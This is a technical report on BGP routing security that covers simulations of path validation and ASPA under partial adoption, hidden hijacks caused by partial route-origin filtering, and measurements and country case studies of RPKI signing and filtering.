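How much path validation can add depends on how much weight operators give a signature when choosing routes. They can rank it above every other criterion, below commercial preference but above path length, or below both, so that it only breaks ties. Lychev and colleagues call these rankings security first, second and third. For each ranking, they worked out which networks would send their traffic to the attacker no matter which others adopted path validation. The remaining share of networks is the most that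 any set of adopters could protect.

| Rank of security | Operators who would choose it | Ceiling on the score | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | about 100% | about 40 points |
| Second | 20% | 89% | 29 points |
| Third | 41% | 75% | 15 points |

The middle column comes from a survey of 100 network operators, 29 of whom didn't answer the question. The most popular ranking thus has the lowest ceiling, and reaching even that ceiling could require every network to adopt.

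The ceilings also apply to the plan by Gill, Schapira and Goldberg to spread path validation through competition for traffic. Their model ranked security third, so even if the cascade had worked, it would have raised the score by at most 15 points.

These figures change little when the map includes more links. Public maps miss many links between peers, so Lychev and colleagues added 552,933 possible ones, more than four times the total number of links on the original map. The baseline rose to 62%, and the two lower ceilings rose to 77% and 90%.

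### The downgrade attack

The ceilings are low because an attacker can get a network to switch from a signed route to an unsigned one. Lychev and colleagues call this a protocol downgrade attack and illustrate it with real networks. AS 21740, a web hosting company, buys its connection from Level 3, one of the largest carriers, and has a free peering link with Cogent, another large carrier.

1. Normally, AS 21740 reaches Level 3 over a signed route one step long. Cogent doesn't offer it a route to Level 3, because Cogent learned its own from a peer and passes such routes only to customers.
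2. The attacker announces an unsigned path that claims a direct link to Level 3. The announcement reaches Cogent through a paying customer, so Cogent prefers it to the genuine route and passes it to all its neighbours.
3. AS 21740 now has a signed route through a provider that it pays and an unsigned route, four steps long, through a peer that it doesn't pay. If it ranks security second or third, it takes the free one, and its traffic goes to the attacker.

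AS 21740 had adopted path validation and had a fully signed route, but neither protected it. It could not identify the new route as false, because honest networks that haven't adopted path validation also send unsigned announcements. It would have kept the signed route if it had ranked security first when choosing between routes. Lychev and colleagues proved that any adopter that ranks security first will keep its signed route, unless that route already passes through the attacker.

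Downgrades make the largest carriers surprisingly hard to protect. These are the map's 13 Tier 1 networks, which have many customers and no providers. Most networks reach a Tier 1 through a provider, the kind of route they rank lowest, so they choose a false route from a customer or a peer instead. When networks rank security second or third among their criteria for choosing routes, about 80% of them will follow a false route to a Tier 1, no matter which networks adopt.

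This makes the Tier 1s poor choices as early adopters, although earlier research had recommended them. When all 13 adopted along with their stub customers, together about 20% of all networks, the adopters' average score rose by less than 0.2 points under either of the lower rankings. When 13 large carriers from the next tier and their stubs adopted instead, the average rose by about 1 point, which still gives networks little reason to adopt.

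A much larger rollout brought a strong overall improvement only if networks ranked security first when choosing routes. Lychev and colleagues simulated adoption by the 13 Tier 1s, the next 100 carriers and all their stubs, about half of the map. With security first, the average score across all destinations rose by about 24 points, and adopters' own scores reached about 97%. With security second, adopters gained 13 to 20 points on average, but the score across all destinations rose much less. For 17 big content companies, which had also adopted, the gain was at least 26 points with security first, 9.4 with it second and 4 with it third.

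When networks rank security second or third in choosing routes, many routes that are signed in normal conditions are lost to downgrades during an attack, and most of the rest belong to networks that would have been safe anyway. Counting signed routes in normal conditions would not have shown this.

### Bystanders who gain and lose

One network's adoption can also help or harm a neighbour that has changed nothing. Lychev and colleagues call these effects collateral benefits and collateral damages. Their examples involve an attack on the music service Pandora.

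The network AS 3267 has two equally long routes to Pandora, both from peers. One is false, and AS 3267 happens to choose it, so traffic from its customer AS 34223, a Russian Internet provider, also goes to the attacker. After AS 3267 adopts path validation, it breaks the tie in favor of the legitimate route because that route is signed. This also protects AS 34223, which hasn't adopted anything. Route filtering likewise protects the customers of networks that adopt it.

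AS 52142, a Polish provider, suffers the damage. Before anyone adopts, it has a legitimate three-step route through its own provider, AS 5617, and a false route that appears to take five steps, so it picks the legitimate one. Then AS 5617 adopts, ranks security second, and replaces its short unsigned route with a signed one of five steps. This lengthens AS 52142's legitimate route to six steps. AS 52142 hasn't adopted and still chooses by length, so it switches to the false route.

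Such damage to bystanders was rare in the simulations, while the benefits made up a sizeable part of the total gain. The damage can't happen when security ranks third, because adopters then never take a longer or more expensive route to get a signed one. Operators prefer this ranking, but it protects the fewest networks.

All these simulations assume that every adopter gives security the same priority when choosing routes, which the survey answers make unlikely. Lychev and colleagues show what can go wrong when priorities differ, using the example of a Norwegian network that puts security first and its Swedish provider, which puts payment first. Normally the Norwegian network uses a signed route through the provider. When a link further along that route fails, both networks switch routes, and the provider starts sending its traffic through the Norwegian network, which is a paying customer.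 After the link is repaired, the provider keeps the new route because it prefers routes through customers, so it doesn't offer the Norwegian network the signed route again until someone intervenes.

### ASPA without the largest carriers

ASPA, which checks routes against signed lists of providers, does much better under partial adoption. Furuness and colleagues simulated it on a map from April 2024, with adoption from 1% to 99% and 1,000 random attacker-victim pairs for each setting. They assumed that every network already filtered by origin and that the victim had always adopted the measure under test. They tracked where traffic actually went, which also catches diversions that a network's own routing table doesn't show.

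In simulations without ASPA, a forged path ending in the right origin drew traffic from about 30% of networks, however many networks filtered by origin. This fits the earlier finding that at least 60% keep a legitimate route. At the level of filtering suggested by one set of measurements, the forged path was already more effective than a plain hijack of the same prefix, but less effective than a hijack of a more specific prefix.

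They then tested ASPA and several rival measures against four kinds of trouble:

- *Forged-origin hijack.* The attacker claims to be directly connected to the victim, as before.
- *Shortest-path hijack.* The attacker looks up who has published lists and announces the shortest false path that they don't rule out.
- *First-number stripping.* The attacker leaves its own number off the path, which makes the path one step shorter. This works only if the neighbour doesn't check that the path begins with the number of the network that sent it.
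- *Accidental leak.* A network passes a route from one provider or peer to another by mistake.

ASPA was highly effective against forged-origin hijacks with randomly chosen adopters, even when none of the Tier 1 networks took part. A forgery from a small network first has to pass from customer to provider, and any provider on the way up that checks the lists can stop it. Results were best when the Tier 1s adopted first. But the benefit almost disappeared when only networks without customers adopted, because they receive most forgeries from their providers, and ASPA can't rule out a forged link to the victim on a path received from a provider. BGPsec, with security ranked third in route selection, helped least of the measures, even at high adoption.

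Attackers can adapt, though, by switching to the shortest-path hijack, which starts to work better than the simple forgery once adoption nears 20% and works much better by 50%. The simple forgery has the shorter path, so it works better while few networks check. As more do, the attacker has to name a chain of real providers that reaches one with no published list. In the first section's example, the hijacker announced "64501 64502 64500" because AS 64502 had not yet published. Each provider that publishes can make the forged path one step longer, and longer paths attract less traffic. At full adoption, an attacker at the edge of the network has no plausible path left.

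Even then, ASPA doesn't protect the customers of an attacking carrier, because its lists include only a network's providers. Furuness and colleagues proposed an extension in which networks also list their peers and customers. This helped a great deal, but even at full adoption the attacker still captured more than 40% of the networks below it, because those networks have no other route to the rest of the Internet.

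Two simpler measures also did well. The first is a mark on each announcement that means "pass this only to customers". It worked as well as ASPA against accidental leaks, and Furuness and colleagues proved that the two are equivalent if adopters themselves don't leak. The second is a filter for providers. A customer with no customers of its own should announce only paths that contain just its own number, so its provider can drop everything else. Against a single attacker that was such a customer, the filter matched ASPA at 50% adoption and stopped every attack at 100%. But an attacker can sign up with a provider that doesn't use the filter. Simulations that place attackers at random don't account for this, so they make partial adoption of the filter look more effective than it would be against a determined attacker.

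### Why earlier studies of ASPA disagreed

Umeda and colleagues in 2023 and Rodday and colleagues in 2024 had concluded from earlier simulations that ASPA does little unless the Tier 1 networks adopt it. Furuness and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how those studies were set up.

Umeda's team simulated about 500 Japanese networks, including only one Tier 1, and only the victim published a list. The victim's providers therefore never forced the attacker to lengthen its path, which convincingly explains why intermediate adopters contributed less than they would in practice.

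Rodday's team chose adopters at random, so the victim was not always among them. ASPA can't stop a forged link to a victim that has published no list. At 20% adoption, only about one victim in five has published one, so the average benefit in such a study is about a fifth of what adopters get. This reflects a different question more than an error. Furuness's design estimates what a network gains from adopting if others have too, which is what the network's operator would want to know. Rodday's is closer to estimating how safe the Internet as a whole becomes, and by that standard partial adoption of ASPA deserves the lower rating.

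Seemingly small choices in how a simulation is set up can even reverse its result. *Ain't How You Deploy* (Barrett, Idom and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulation software and also found that ASPA combined with origin validation performed consistently well. But in its simulations, victims did worse under ASPA as more networks adopted it. Furuness's simulations show the opposite, as one would expect from how ASPA works, so the 2024 paper's result probably comes from its set-up.

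### Hijacks that partial filtering hides

Route filtering has a problem of its own in partial adoption. The first section described how a network can filter out a false route and still lose its traffic, because a network further along has accepted the route. Chen and colleagues measured how common this could be. Here is a simplified version of their example:

```
   A ------- B ------- C ------- E (holder)
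                       |
                       F
                       |
                       G (hijacker)
```

E holds a block of addresses and has signed a ROA for it. G announces a more specific part of the block. Suppose that each network passes on every route it accepts. The outcome depends on who filters:

| Who filters | Hijacked, and can see the false route | Hijacked, but can't see it | Safe |
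|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A, B, C, F | none | none |
| Only B | C, F | A, B | none |
| Only C | F | none | A, B, C |

If B filters, it drops the false route and doesn't pass it on to its neighbour A. Both still send their traffic through C, which forwards it to the hijacker. B's filter therefore protects no network, and it hides the hijack from A and B, two of the four victims. The same filter at C would have protected three networks.

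To estimate the risk across the Internet, Chen and colleagues combined three sets of measurements and counted 7,275 of 77,600 networks as filtering in March 2025. They computed 8.3 billion routes and checked every combination of victim, target and hijacker. Each number in the table is the chance that a hijack succeeds for a random combination. Each total is the sum of the visible and hidden cases in the two rows above it, which can't overlap because the victim either has a route to the hijacker or doesn't.

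| Hijack of a more specific prefix | Without filtering | With filtering as of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to the victim | 0.986 | 0.419 |
| Hidden from the victim | 0 | 0.141 |
| Total | 0.986 | 0.560 |

Visible hijacks fall by 57.5%, but total exposure falls by only about 43%, because a quarter of the hijacks that disappear from view still succeed. Chen and colleagues stress that hidden hijacks rise from zero to 14.1%. These hijacks would have been possible without filtering too, but partial filtering removes the warning in about a quarter of the hijacks that still succeed. For hijacks of the same prefix, the effect is negligible: the hidden risk is 0.002, compared with a visible risk of 0.106.

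Success rates vary widely around these averages from one hijacker to another. The median hijacker succeeds in 58% of visible hijacks of a more specific prefix, but a quarter of hijackers succeed in 0.1% or less. Filtering close to the hijacker stops the false route before it spreads, so protection depends heavily on where an attack starts. A hijacker that can choose its provider would succeed much more often than the average suggests.

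Just 245 networks that accept false routes divert the traffic in 80% of the hidden cases, so filtering at those networks would do far more good than filtering at 245 random ones.

Hidden hijacks become more common as filtering spreads, then less common. The combined hidden risk was 0.105 in October 2023, when the researchers identified 778 filtering networks, and 0.145 in March 2025. In their projections, it falls to 0.101 if another 10% of networks filter, and to almost nothing once more than 40% do. They projected this by lowering the standard for counting a network as filtering, which assumes that the networks already rejecting some false routes will be the next to adopt fully.

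Chen and colleagues also checked the model against 318 recorded incidents, and it flagged 95.9% of them as possible. This supports the model less than the percentage suggests, because a model that flagged every combination would score 100%, and nobody can compile a list of hijacks that could not have happened to test for false alarms. The study also found only 22 distinct incidents of this kind, so most of the 318 must be repeat sightings.

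### Hidden hijacks in real routing data

The researchers searched for real cases by comparing daily routing tables from over 370 networks during the first two months of 2025. They looked for a network that had only the legitimate route while another network along that route had a false one. They found 110 distinct incidents, 91 of which involved a more specific prefix. In 67 of them, the records pointed to careless administration, such as an operator leasing out addresses without updating the registries. The other 43 had no such explanation, but that doesn't prove they were attacks. About 70% lasted a week or less. Over 40% were visible from only one of the networks supplying data, so the search probably missed many more.

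One case involved SingNet, a Singaporean provider that holds 203.127.0.0/16. Innove Communications was announcing 203.127.225.0/24, which lies inside that block. The carrier SEACOM filtered the false route, but its traffic to SingNet went through TI Sparkle, which accepted the route. On 10 February 2025, the researchers used SEACOM's public query tool to compare its routing table with the path its packets took. The table held valid routes to the /16 and nothing for the /24, but a test packet to an address in the /24 still reached Innove.

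It was probably a mistake, since Innove belongs to Globe Telecom, whose main shareholder, SingTel, runs SingNet. The researchers reported the case to Globe the same day, and it last appeared in their data on 24 April. Intentional or not, it sent the traffic of SEACOM's customers to the wrong network.

SEACOM had received the false route and discarded it, so it had some evidence of the hijack. In the comments on APNIC's *Understanding stealthy BGP hijacking risk in the ROV era* (2025), a reader suggested that such a network could discard all traffic to the smaller block. Yihao Chen, who led the research, agreed that this would stop the hijack, but replied that operators generally consider it too aggressive. It cuts off the destination, and an attacker could provoke such outages on purpose. A gentler option is to look for another route that avoids the networks named in the rejected announcement.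 Operators could also share lists of the routes they drop, so that others learn of hijacks they can't see. Li, Chen and colleagues have since described the problem to the IETF in an informational draft, *Risk of Stealthy BGP Hijacking under Incomplete Adoption of Route Origin Validation* (2026).

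## Measurements of which networks sign and which filter

By July 2026, address holders had signed about two thirds of the prefixes that networks announce. Estimates of how many networks filter range from about one in twenty to one in four, depending on the method. Part of the gap between signing and filtering is real, because signing takes little effort and a network that filters can lose some connectivity. The rest comes from comparing a count of public records with inferences about how routers behave. It is similarly difficult to find out which AI companies have adopted a safety measure, because a published policy is much easier to observe than a working check.

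### Counting signed routes

Counting signed routes only requires comparing a list of announced routes with the public ROAs. NIST's *Validation Results of Unique IPv4 Prefix/Origin Pairs using Global RPKI* does this every day. It classifies every pair of prefix and origin in the tables of a collector in Oregon, a machine that receives copies of routes from many networks.

The signed share was below 20% in 2019. *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* (Li, Wan and Chung, 2026) found that it rose from 43.6% to 52.8% between January 2023 and July 2024. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reported that, by NIST's count, signed routes became a majority of IPv4 routes around 1 May 2024. Signed routes had become a majority of IPv6 routes in late 2023.

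Growth has since sped up. APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2025) found valid ROAs for 58.9% of prefixes on 27 December, as seen from Japan. The same count in APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) was 66.6% on 20 June. Jumps in countries such as Indonesia and China, described in the next section, contributed to the rise.

The carrier Hurricane Electric counts IPv4 and IPv6 prefixes together. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) gives its figures for 26 July 2026, when 67.16% of all prefixes were signed (65.58% for IPv4 and 73.52% for IPv6). The total had fallen from 67.43% four weeks earlier because the routing table grew by 29,000 prefixes, while the number of signed prefixes grew by only about 15,000.

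These percentages all count prefixes, so a /24 counts as much as a block thousands of times its size. Other units give different results. According to the engineer Job Snijders's annual RPKI review, published by APNIC (2026), the number of ROAs rose by 23% during 2025, from 280,692 to 344,209. The number of distinct IPv4 addresses they cover rose by only 10%, to 1.82 billion, or about 42% of all possible IPv4 addresses. Most of the new ROAs must therefore have covered small blocks, or blocks that already had a ROA.

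Signing covers a larger share of traffic than of routes. Madory works for Kentik, a company that monitors traffic for network operators, and found that 70.3% of the traffic in its data went to signed routes in spring 2024, when only half of all routes were signed. The big content companies and consumer Internet providers had signed early. By the end of that year the figure was about 74%, according to Snijders's previous review, posted on a RIPE mailing list (RIPE 2025). Traffic probably better reflects how much ordinary users benefit from signing, although some vital services, such as the system that looks up domain names, produce very little traffic.

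### Looking for the effects of filtering

An operator's announcement that it filters invalid routes can be true but misleading. The US carrier Zayo announced in 2022 that it was rejecting invalid routes from its peers. According to Madory, this made little difference, because nearly all of its big peers were already rejecting such routes. Zayo began rejecting invalid routes from its own customers only in April 2024. Researchers therefore look for the effects of filtering instead of relying on operators' announcements.

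One effect is that invalid routes don't travel as far. Madory counted how many of the networks that feed a public collector had each invalid route in their tables. The average fell from 82.5 networks at the start of 2022 to 62.5 in April 2024, a drop of 24%. The reach of routes that engineers had deliberately made invalid for testing fell similarly. Even in 2022, being invalid had reduced a route's reach by half to two thirds. Madory mainly credits the largest carriers, those that don't buy transit from anyone. By April 2024, all but one of them rejected invalid routes.

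This method shows how much filtering achieves, but it doesn't identify every network that filters. APNIC Labs, APNIC's research arm, instead tests whether users can load something from an invalid address. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that these tests found filtering at 26.6% of vantage points in February 2026, when 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid. The filtering rate was 61.3% in the North American registry's region, 35.3% in the European one and 13.2% in the Asia-Pacific.

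The regions that sign the most routes differ from those that filter the most. Holders in South East Asia had signed 92.4% of their IPv4 routes, far above the world average. Holders in Indonesia had signed about 90%, but only a little over 22% of vantage points there were behind a filter. APNIC notes that a country's filtering rate can rise quickly once a few of its large transit providers start filtering, so the rate depends on far fewer decisions than signing does.

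For a third method, RoVista, researchers at Virginia Tech look for live servers in prefixes whose announced routes are already invalid, then test whether machines in some 32,000 networks can exchange traffic with them. They can't log in to those machines, so they infer the answer from the counter each machine uses to number the packets it sends. If no machine in a network can reach the servers, the invalid routes are being filtered. *RoVista* (Li 2023) acknowledges that an upstream provider could be doing this filtering rather than the network itself.

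RoVista is also running out of invalid prefixes to test with. As more carriers filter, fewer of them stay reachable at all, and the number the researchers could use fell from between 40 and 50 to about five.

### The false-record experiment

The same group has since built a test that separates a network's own filtering from its provider's. In Li, Xu and Chung's *RScope (or RoVista+)*, they make their own legitimate route look invalid, but only to a few networks at a time. It works like this:

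1. The researchers announce a prefix they hold from their own network, which they call AS 777 in their example. They sign a correct ROA for it, so every network can reach it.
2. They run the server that publishes this ROA. Validators, the programs that download and check ROAs for routers, have to fetch it from them, so they can send different validators different records.
3. They create a false ROA that authorises AS 666 instead, and send it to one validator. All the others still receive the correct one.
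4. Networks that filter using that validator now classify the genuine announcement as invalid and drop it. Nothing changes for the rest.
5. The researchers send test packets from the prefix to machines all over the Internet. If a machine used to answer and has stopped, it has probably lost its route back. Its network, or one that it depends on, must be filtering with that validator's data.

The false record has to go to one validator at a time. If every validator received it, the largest carriers would all drop the route, and most of the Internet would lose contact with the addresses it leads to, whether or not the smaller networks filtered.

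The fifth step still doesn't distinguish a filtering network from the customer of one, so Li and colleagues compare when networks lose contact. Routers fetch data from their validator on their own schedules, every ten minutes by default, so two networks that share a validator but filter separately will usually drop the route at different moments. A customer that relies on its provider's filter loses contact at the same moment as the provider, in every repetition. When the researchers sent the false record to Comcast's private validator, 94 networks lost contact simultaneously, which points to one filter upstream of them. Users of Cloudflare's public validator lost contact at scattered times, as expected if they filter independently.

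Of the 21,827 networks tested, 2,942 (13.5%) were protected. Only 1,127 (5.2%) did their own filtering. The other 1,815, or 62% of the protected networks, were protected entirely by other networks' filtering. The economic models treat this upstream protection as a reason not to adopt.

The 13.5% figure probably understates protection against a real hijack. Suppose a network has two providers, and both filter but use different validators. In the experiment, only one provider receives the false record and drops the route. The network stays connected through the other provider, so it doesn't count as protected. In a real hijack, both providers would reject the false route.

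Just over half (52%) of the networks that filter depend on a single validator, although the standard advice is to use several. A changed record takes 60 to 120 minutes to take effect end to end, so a short hijack could be over before a newly signed ROA stopped it.

The researchers have had difficulty extending the experiment in IPv4 because they need addresses whose records they can publish from their own server. Neither the brokers that lease out addresses nor the researchers' university offers this.

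### Why the estimates disagree

Li, Wan and Chung cite RoVista's finding that filtering protects 23.3% of networks. Ipregistry quotes measurements in which 12.3% of networks were fully protected and 36.2% did no validation. The table lists these figures with the others, including the count that Chen and colleagues used in their simulations of hidden hijacks.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
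| APNIC Labs, February 2026 | Vantage points behind a filter | 26.6% |
| RoVista | Networks protected by their own or a provider's filter | 23.3% |
| RScope | The same, testing one validator at a time | 13.5% |
| Ipregistry | Networks with full protection | 12.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, March 2025 | Networks judged to filter | 9.4% |
| RScope | Networks that filter for themselves | 5.2% |

Most of the disagreement is about what to count. If one large provider starts to filter, the number of filtering networks rises by one, but the number of protected networks may rise by a hundred. The number of protected users may rise even more if the provider serves a large part of a country.

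The measured adoption rate also depends on how much validation counts as adoption. In the figures that Ipregistry quotes, 12% of networks are fully protected and 64% show at least some sign of validation, so about half are in between. Many networks really do filter only some invalid routes. Zayo spent two years filtering its peers but not its customers, and some transit providers make exceptions for particular invalid prefixes.

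The measured level of protection also depends on the choice of test routes. RoVista uses only invalid prefixes for which no legitimate alternative route exists. *Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) also includes prefixes that have an alternative. Between April and July 2026, the study traced the path of test packets 169.5 million times, from 1,811 networks towards 2,764 IPv6 prefixes with invalid announcements. Where an alternative existed, fewer than 10% of the traces led only towards the invalid origin, compared with about a quarter where none did. Yet nearly every network in the study sent some traffic towards an invalid origin, so the result also depends on whether one counts traces or fully protected networks.

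On the day the researchers analysed most closely, 95% of these traces had gaps where a router hadn't responded, so the researchers had to infer the direction from the routers that had.

The counts of protected networks are more useful to an address holder deciding whether a signature is worth having, but the 5.2% figure is better for forecasting who will adopt a measure, because it counts the operators that decided to act.

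*Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly*, from the Dutch domain registry SIDN, argues that low adoption among small networks is not a concern because all the backbone providers and major Internet providers already filter, which stops bad routes before they reach small networks. This is right about a false route that has to cross a backbone. But a false route can also spread through peering links and from provider to customer without crossing one, so small networks remain exposed to hidden hijacks.

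### What filtering costs the filterer

APNIC says filtering lags behind signing because operators see little risk in signing but worry that a filter will drop legitimate traffic. Li and colleagues' study of invalid prefixes shows that the worry is justified, though the damage is smaller than one might expect.

Researchers collected 42,654 different invalid prefixes over 18 months. The number present on a given day fell only from 7,989 to 6,802, or about 0.6% of all prefixes, even as signing spread. They attributed 96.9% of the invalid prefixes to misconfigurations. A filter would therefore reject about 31 prefixes whose announcers were probably entitled to announce them for every one that remains unexplained.

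Simple errors, such as announcing a smaller block than the ROA allows, account for most of these. Earlier methods could explain 83.1% of the prefixes. Much of the remainder came from two business practices that public routing data doesn't reveal:

- *Leasing.* IPv4 addresses are scarce, so holders rent them out, but they usually keep control of the ROAs. In July 2023, one network was announcing a block that it had apparently leased through the broker IPXO, while the ROA still named an earlier tenant.
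- *Hidden transit.* A company may ask a provider to announce its block under the provider's own AS number, for example so that the provider can screen out attack traffic. If the company forgets to add that number to its ROA, the announcement looks exactly like a hijack.

The classification relies on patterns, such as whether the announcing network has several other customers with valid routes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it might therefore mistake a hijacker who took over a leased block for a tenant who made an error. But when they checked 208 invalid prefixes announced by known hijackers, their method labelled none as misconfigured. They also wrote to the holders of doubtful prefixes, and all 174 organisations that replied confirmed that the cause was an error.

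To measure the damage, the researchers found a responding machine in each of 6,152 invalid prefixes in June 2024 and tried to reach these machines from 5,043 measuring devices in 1,681 networks. At least one device couldn't reach the machine in 3.1% of the prefixes. Traffic to 18.5% of the prefixes entered through a different provider from the one the holder had chosen. Such a detour can bypass a service that screens out attacks. Where the researchers could compare the paths before and after a repair, 39.2% of the detours had added more than 100 milliseconds of delay.

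If 0.6% of prefixes are invalid and 3.1% of those are unreachable from somewhere, filtering cuts off roughly one announced prefix in 5,000, and only for some users. The share is small because most invalid prefixes lie inside a larger block with an acceptable route. When a filter drops the narrower route, traffic follows the wider one, often to the same network. But 24 of the 191 prefixes that some devices couldn't reach had a valid alternative route. A common reason for these failures was that the network leasing out the addresses received the traffic and didn't forward it to the customer using them.

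Even a few outages can deter an operator from filtering if its customers notice them but don't notice the hijacks that filtering blocked. The ROA errors that cause these outages are also easy to miss. None of the eight Internet providers that Li and colleagues surveyed automatically checked its ROAs against its live announcements. At three of them, one team sometimes announced routes before another team had updated the ROAs.

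Holders do fix faulty records, but mostly when the faults cause trouble:

| Effect of the faulty record | Fixed within a day | Fixed within two months |
|---|---|---|
| Some networks lose contact | 34.2% | 98.7% |
| Traffic takes an unintended path | 10.8% | 70.2% |
| No measured damage | 1.2% | 40.6% |

Filtering turns an otherwise harmless error in the address records into a lost connection. Networks that filter early put up with complaints from their own users, and in doing so push address holders to correct the records for everyone who filters later. Filtering should therefore cause fewer complaints as more networks adopt it, at least where one organisation can correct the error by itself. Repairs take longer when two organisations have to cooperate. Holders fixed only 15.2% of the connection failures on directly leased blocks within a day, compared with 39.5% of those caused by a mismatch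 within a single organisation.

Some operators appear to avoid complaints by letting known errors through. Tian and colleagues found that, where no alternative route existed, invalid prefixes with an innocent explanation were reachable from many more networks than unexplained ones. They suggest that operators keep carrying such routes to preserve connectivity. Five of the eight providers in the survey were still announcing invalid routes, although all eight said they had fully deployed filtering. Such exceptions make sense for the customers concerned, but they mean that a network described as filtering may still carry some invalid routes.

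### Path validation

Far fewer networks have adopted path validation. BGPsec, a standard since 2017, is still essentially undeployed, according to Ipregistry, which draws on a July 2026 RIPE Labs analysis.

ASPA adoption is growing fast from almost nothing. Snijders counted 56 networks with a published list of providers at the end of 2023, 87 a year later and 556 at the end of 2025. Hurricane Electric counted 2,229 on 26 July 2026, or 2.54% of the networks in its routing table. Much of the increase came after the European and North American registries opened their services. APNIC opened its service on 9 July 2026, according to Anurag Bhatia of Hurricane Electric, so its members had barely started publishing lists by the time of that count.

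All these figures count published lists, not the networks that check paths against them. Routers have been slow to support these checks. In February 2026, FastNetMon reported that the open-source routing programs BIRD and OpenBGPD could check paths, while Cisco was still building and testing the feature for its large routers.

An operator can also check the lists before routes reach its routers. Hurricane Electric does this for all its customers and peers, according to the NANOG mailing-list post *Hurricane Electric now supports ASPA for route filtering*. It checks the lists when it generates the filters that determine which prefixes it accepts, and it planned to add monitoring for routes that become invalid after it accepts them. Experiments like the one with false ROAs will be needed to find out how many other networks enforce the lists, and Li and colleagues are extending theirs to ASPA.

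## Cases in which adoption jumped or stalled

Countries and companies often do nothing about routing security for years and then change within months. Something specific usually happened just before the change, so these cases are the best available evidence on what gets networks to adopt. The evidence is much weaker than a controlled experiment would provide, because several things tend to change at once and the people who report a success often ran the campaign they credit for it. But the order of events rules out some popular explanations, including the usual one for Indonesia. Most of the methods involved, such as defaults, public lists, regulation and voluntary codes, are also available for AI safety measures.

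### China's registry signs for the carriers

In February 2026, China was the largest gap in the signed records. That month, the chair of a meeting of Asia-Pacific operators suggested targeted outreach to Chinese networks, according to MANRS's *Routing Security SIG at APRICOT 2026, Jakarta, Indonesia* (2026). By July the gap had mostly closed. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that coverage had risen from 4% to 81% since April. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) counts addresses instead, and reports that the share of Chinese addresses in valid routes rose from 3.7% to 83.0% in the year to September.

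CNNIC, China's national address registry, published the ROAs. A single ROA can hold thousands of entries, each linking one prefix to a network. Kentik counted 2,336 entries under CNNIC on 1 April and 95,535 on 20 July. One ROA, apparently for China Mobile's backbone, grew from 69 entries to 19,975. The number of networks named in the records rose from 290 to 806, but ten of them account for about 52% of the new entries, and five of those ten belong to China Mobile. A few organisations could therefore produce most of the jump by agreeing to it.

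Preparations had been under way for months. CNNIC held a forum on routing security in October 2025 and published the *RPKI Deployment Guide* (杨, 张 and colleagues, 2025), written with China Mobile and the research arms of China Telecom and China Unicom. The guide advises beginners to let the registry sign for them. It makes signing a responsibility of every address holder but filtering optional. CNNIC (2026) also lists a test across several networks and three training courses during 2025, the last with over 240 participants.

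The guide promotes RPKI partly for political reasons. It treats routing security as a matter of national sovereignty, cites a US government roadmap on the subject, and warns that networks without RPKI may become harder to reach and end up marginalised.

Hijacks of address blocks belonging to the same three carriers did not trigger the decision. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) dates the first of them to 10 June, about two months after the signing began. The hijacks may have sped up the later stages, since none of the 13 blocks hit first had a ROA at the time and 12 have one now.

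A government order is harder to rule out because the three carriers are state-owned, and outsiders could not tell whether they had been told to sign or had chosen to.

South Korea is a rough comparison for China. In March 2026 APNIC expected both countries to improve because their national registries had made commitments. When Kentik described the Chinese jump a few months later, South Korean coverage was still nearly 0%. Besides the commitment, China had a registry that was publishing records in bulk.

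None of this shows that Chinese networks filter. In May 2026, APNIC and a Chinese partner, NNIX, agreed to set up a local copy of APNIC's records in Hangzhou so that Chinese operators could check routes more efficiently (APNIC, 2026). The agreement suggests that filtering in China still needed some preparation.

China's jump was the largest, but IPinfo found that Egypt also went from 23% to 99% in the same year, and Kazakhstan from 16% to 84%. IPinfo doesn't explain these rises, but such large changes in a single year are easiest where a few organisations hold most of a country's addresses.

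### Indonesia's exchange point came late

People often cite Indonesia, which has thousands of address holders, as proof that a chokepoint can force everyone to adopt. The chokepoint is the Indonesia Internet Exchange (IIX), where 791 networks connect to swap traffic. According to the MANRS report, Indonesia's coverage rose from 1% in November 2020 to 86% in February 2025, and IIX began strictly rejecting invalid routes in 2023. APNIC (2026) calls that policy a major "forcing function" behind adoption.

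The dates don't support the idea that the exchange caused the rise in coverage. *Securing The Indonesia Routing Table* (Lumintarjo, 2026) gives a monthly series from IDNIC, the national registry, in which coverage had reached 64% by August 2021 and 76% by early 2023. About three quarters of the rise to 86% therefore happened at least 16 months before the exchange rejected any routes. Growth didn't speed up afterwards either. It averaged about 7 points a year from August 2021 to July 2023 and about 5 points a year from then until February 2026, though some slowing is natural when few unsigned blocks remain.

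The registry's presentations give different dates for the start of the rise. IDNIC (2021) dates the 1% figure to 2019 and Lumintarjo dates it to 2020, while Arif (2025), in *IDNIC-APJII Update*, reports 22.1% for 2020.

| Source | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDNIC | 1% | 31.9% | 39.7% | | | |
| Arif | | 22.1% | 66.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% | 83.4% |
| Lumintarjo | | 1% (Nov) | 64% (Aug) | 76% (early) | 80% (Feb) | 86% (Feb) |

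The jump from 1% to 64% in nine months may therefore be partly an artefact. But in both longer series, most of the growth came before 2023.

The exchange's rules also give networks little reason to sign. According to IIX, its servers accept valid routes and drop invalid ones. If a route has no ROA, they fall back on older databases of which networks may announce which routes, so an unsigned network can stay connected. A network that has signed but made a mistake risks having its routes dropped. This usefully pushes such networks to correct their records, but on its own the policy might even make a cautious operator put off signing.

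IIX also cannot cut anyone off, because a route it drops can often get through somewhere else. In *Routing at Scale* (2026), Takeuchi, the deputy chief of IIX, counts more than 15 exchange points in Jakarta and over 60 across the country, and mentions one provider that connects to 12 exchanges in Jakarta alone.

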